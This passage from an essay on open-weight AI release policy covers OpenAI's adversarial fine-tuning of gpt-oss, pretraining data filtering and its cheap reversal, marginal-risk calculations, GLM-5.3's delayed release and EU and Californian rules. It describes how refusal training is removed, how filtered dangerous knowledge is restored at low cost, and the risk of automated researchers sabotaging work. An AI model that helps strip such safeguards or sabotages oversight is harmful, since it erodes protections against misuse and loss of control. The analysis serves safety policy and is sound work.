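Open release has more effect on who else can automate AI research. A state or large company with plenty of chips but no comparable model could start automating its own research without building or stealing one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would not bind it, and it might not monitor its automated researchers for sabotage. Open release would therefore spread the risk of loss of control to more organisations, although Tse and colleagues leave that risk out of their framework for lack of evidence.

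Spreading the ability to automate research might also help preserve checks on power. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Open weights would help rivals most if the leader were only slightly ahead. An open model from four months ago would do little to restrain a leader three years ahead in ability.

Downloaders with few chips would usually do better to wait for the next open model than to try to improve the current one. At 0.32 of the original pace, a year of research gains them less than four months of progress. If open developers keep their four-month lag, the models they publish over that year will advance by at least a year of progress. A small actor's own research would matter mainly if open releases stopped, or if the actor wanted a dangerous ability that no developer was willing to publish.

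## What each limit would require of a developer releasing weights

A developer can test a model for biological danger and remove some of that danger before publishing its weights. Research ability is much harder to remove. A limit based on marginal risk depends on how soon others could get a similar ability anyway.

### Testing a model at its worst

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to show that the model would stay below its biological threshold even after skilled people had modified it. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. OpenAI therefore did this further training itself.

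The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on biological tasks while it used a web browser. Some tasks came from public and internal datasets. For others, they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They focused on this skill because it was where gpt-oss trailed human experts most.

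The table compares the retrained model with the expert scores in the study and in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
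| Finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median) | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower |

The retrained model knew a lot, but it was poor at working out why an experiment had failed. It beat o3 by one percentage point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. On four further tests run by SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its High threshold for biology, and it judged gpt-oss to be below that threshold too.

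The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models, starting with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while they were working, and both were about as good at biology as the retrained gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent.

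This was a much harder test than checking whether the published model refuses dangerous requests. It could still have missed something, because the researchers had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had originally filtered out. They acknowledge that this retraining might have made the model more capable.

Passing the test has also become harder for the best open models. In 2025 OpenAI could use o3, a closed model still below High, for the test. The GPT-6.2 models meet High, so an open model that matched them would fail. The researchers had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

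### How OpenAI assessed research ability

The researchers retrained gpt-oss for biology and cyberattacks but not for AI research. They thought the model was far below the High threshold for AI research and that a little more training was unlikely to change that. Its earlier training had already included extensive work on software and research problems, so they expected to find little hidden ability.

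Their cyber experiment gives some support to this reasoning. Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges hardly improved it, and without hints it solved none of the simulated network attacks. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Those weaknesses would hold back a research agent too, and brief specialised training did not fix them.

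OpenAI did run research benchmarks on gpt-oss without the extra training. The model card reports three: fixing issues in real software, reproducing code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, and replicating published AI papers from scratch. On reproducing code changes, the gpt-oss models scored only two percentage points below o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not improve on its existing models and clearly fell short of the High threshold.

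Skipping the retraining was reasonable for a model that far below the threshold, but it would not be for an open model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found to meet the High threshold. Its developer would have to train it as intensively on AI research tasks as OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology, and allow for better tools that might appear after release.

The developer would also have to choose a threshold that applies to a single model, as OpenAI's High level roughly does. Anthropic's threshold and the one that Anterola and colleagues propose depend on a company's pace of progress. A developer could stay below such a threshold because it lacked the chips to speed up its own research, then publish a model that a richer company could use to speed up its research.

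### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A developer whose model is too capable in biology might still meet the limit by releasing a version without the dangerous knowledge. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, since RAND found that such safeguards are cheap to remove. Leaving the dangerous material out of the pretraining data is more promising. Models learn most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

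In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used a keyword search to flag documents containing at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In a milder version, they used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

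The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and no worse on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments).

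That is a big improvement, but an attacker could still afford to undo it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a high-end graphics processor and costs around $50. This assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model. Those requirements would stop many novices, but only until a more skilled group published a retrained copy.

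Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost that rose from around $1 for a model with 150 million parameters to between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. The cost might therefore be considerably higher for the largest models, but nobody has shown that it would deter a serious attacker.

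A newer method makes the knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pretrains a model on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting it to do worse on the unwanted subject. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much training text as it did after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the $50 attack would cost about $1,000, which an individual could still afford.

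Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents.

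This weakness matters because people increasingly use models with web access. In the gpt-oss study, the gains in biology came mostly from the browser and from ending refusals. Filtering does much more to stop a novice who doesn't know what to look for than to stop someone who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them. It is also more useful for practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

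Mild filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It did not halve those datasets for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. Half a dataset still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so a developer relying on data removal to meet a biological limit would need to filter much more strictly and then attack its own model to check that the removal worked.

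### What could satisfy a research limit

Data removal is far less promising for limiting research automation. The biological filter could leave general ability intact because it removed a narrow area of knowledge. A research filter would have to remove code, mathematics and much of computer science, which would make the model a poor programming assistant.

A narrower filter could remove only the literature on training large AI models, leaving the model able to write ordinary software. But anyone who downloads the model could easily give it the missing papers and code, many of which are public, and a model that programs well and can read them is already a useful research assistant.

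Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines a dangerous ability to a small subset of a model's parameters during training. The developer can delete those parameters before release and keep the full version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far done this only at small scale. The approach seems better suited to virology than to research automation, because a model uses its research skills in many other tasks.

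Encryption might let a developer publish weights that run only on approved hardware with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues regard this as promising, though nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of the best models. The developer would also keep control over who can use the model, which open release is supposed to give up.

A developer could publish a weaker model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss while keeping its best models on its own servers. This meets a limit on AI research automation, but only because the developer withholds the models that the limit covers.

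Delaying release does not bring a model under a fixed limit either. OpenAI measures research assistance against a 2024 baseline, so a model above its High level in November 2026 will still be above it in 2028. Waiting can help only if the limit changes as other models improve, in which case the developer is judging marginal risk.

The benefit of delaying release also depends on the hazard. Before a model that is good at hacking comes out, defenders can use it to find and fix software flaws. Before a model that is good at biology comes out, governments could improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, but this takes much longer than updating software. Research automation has no comparable fix. A delay would give governments and companies time to agree on oversight, though they might not use it.

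Only withholding the model clearly satisfies a strict limit on AI research automation. Such a limit is therefore more restrictive than a biological one, which a developer can sometimes meet while still releasing a model that is good at most other things.

### Who gains from a release

Commey turns marginal risk into a calculation. Each group that cannot use a withheld model finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ, perhaps by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. The chance that it has found one after *t* years is

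1 − e^(−λ*t*).

If the ability is worth *q* to the group, then compared with withholding the model, immediate release adds

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to what the group can expect to have at that time. The table uses Commey's baseline rates, which are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. The percentages are shares of *q*.

| Group | Rate λ, per year | Average time to a substitute | Added after 4 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
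|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 73% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

After a year, a sophisticated adversary would probably have found a substitute anyway, so release adds 39% of the ability on average (e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39). Defenders gain 50% of it because they find substitutes more slowly. Opportunists gain nearly all of it because they have almost no other route.

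Commey's baseline also assumes that the ability is worth slightly more to sophisticated adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With these values, release adds about 0.43 units for the adversaries after a year and 0.47 for the defenders. A modest change in the assumptions would reverse this small advantage to defenders.

The calculation gives a stronger reason to withhold biological ability than research ability. The lower biological threshold concerns novices, most of whom count as opportunists. Using an automated researcher well takes a lot of computing power, so the groups that could do it are mostly well funded and may already have a substitute. The release would do as much harm through a sophisticated group as through an opportunist only if each unit of ability were about 2.6 times as harmful in that group's hands (1 ÷ 0.39).

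A state with millions of automated researchers could do far more damage than most lone attackers with a chatbot. The upper biological threshold also concerns expert teams, so a marginal-risk test could be fairly lenient there too, even though the weapons are worse.

The opportunists' figure holds only if other developers also hold back. Suppose instead that comparable open models appear after four months on average, in line with recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Every group then finds substitutes at a rate of at least 3 a year, and release adds at most 5% after one year (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05), even for novices. Each developer can use the others' likely releases to justify its own. The gpt-oss researchers recommended also considering the absolute level of risk, to keep risk from building up over a series of such releases.

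Commey also compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders performs slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and permanent control performs much worse than both.

That ranking changes easily. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards was best in 43.6% and permanent control in 18.3%. Control was best in 38.2% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was most harmful and 2.5% where it was least harmful. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities, but they show that the best choice depends heavily on how much harm unskilled attackers could do, which is also the main uncertainty about biological uplift.

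### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

One developer has already tried giving defenders a head start. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model in these skills by letting it practise in controlled environments. During the delay, it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It also published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported.

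Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, which later co-authored work with Z.AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

Whether two weeks was enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out:

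μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5). A two-week delay gives them a 9% chance of being protected in time, and a one-year delay gives them 70%. If defenders need an average of two weeks instead, a two-week delay gives them a 62% chance. A short delay can therefore help with fixing particular flaws that the model has already found, but it does little for organisations that take months to update their systems.

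Z.AI published the weights after the two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.AI said it delayed the release because of cyber capability, so the release sets a precedent for staged publication but not for a limit based on biology or research automation.

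### Release zones

The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones and uses GLM-5.3 as an example of how to stage a release. A green model is safe enough to publish even if users remove its safeguards. A yellow model is tolerable only with protective measures, such as limiting access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted version while the developer decides whether to release the weights. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends publication.

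Tse and colleagues want developers to classify a model by considering together where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. The same model could therefore be red today and yellow later if defences improve. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement because the framework has no formula for weighing the four factors. A developer that wanted to release a model could be optimistic about society's defences.

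The yellow zone is hard to apply to a model whose weights will eventually be released, because vetting and monitoring end for that copy on the day of publication. A developer should therefore publish a yellow model only if it has become green, either because further tests were reassuring or because defenders have used the delay to prepare, and the passing of two weeks is not evidence of either.

The red lines don't cover research automation, so a developer following this framework could release the weights of a model past OpenAI's High level for research automation if the model was safe enough in the areas the red lines do cover.

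### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, names four main hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists research automation as a capability that can contribute to such risks, but not as a main hazard itself. Openly licensed models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

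California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The law names the risks of a model giving expert-level help with biological and similar weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research would count only if it led to one of these. The law covers open weights because it treats making a model available for others to copy and modify as deployment.

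Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a capability level, in biology or research automation, above which a developer must keep weights private. Both leave developers to set their own thresholds and explain how they will manage the risks, though the rules cover biology more clearly than research automation.

The European rules can also apply to people who modify an open model. Someone who significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. A company that retrained a filtered model to restore its knowledge of dangerous viruses might therefore have to test it and report incidents. An anonymous group that did the same and posted the result online would be breaking the same rules, but regulators would have to identify the group before they could enforce them.
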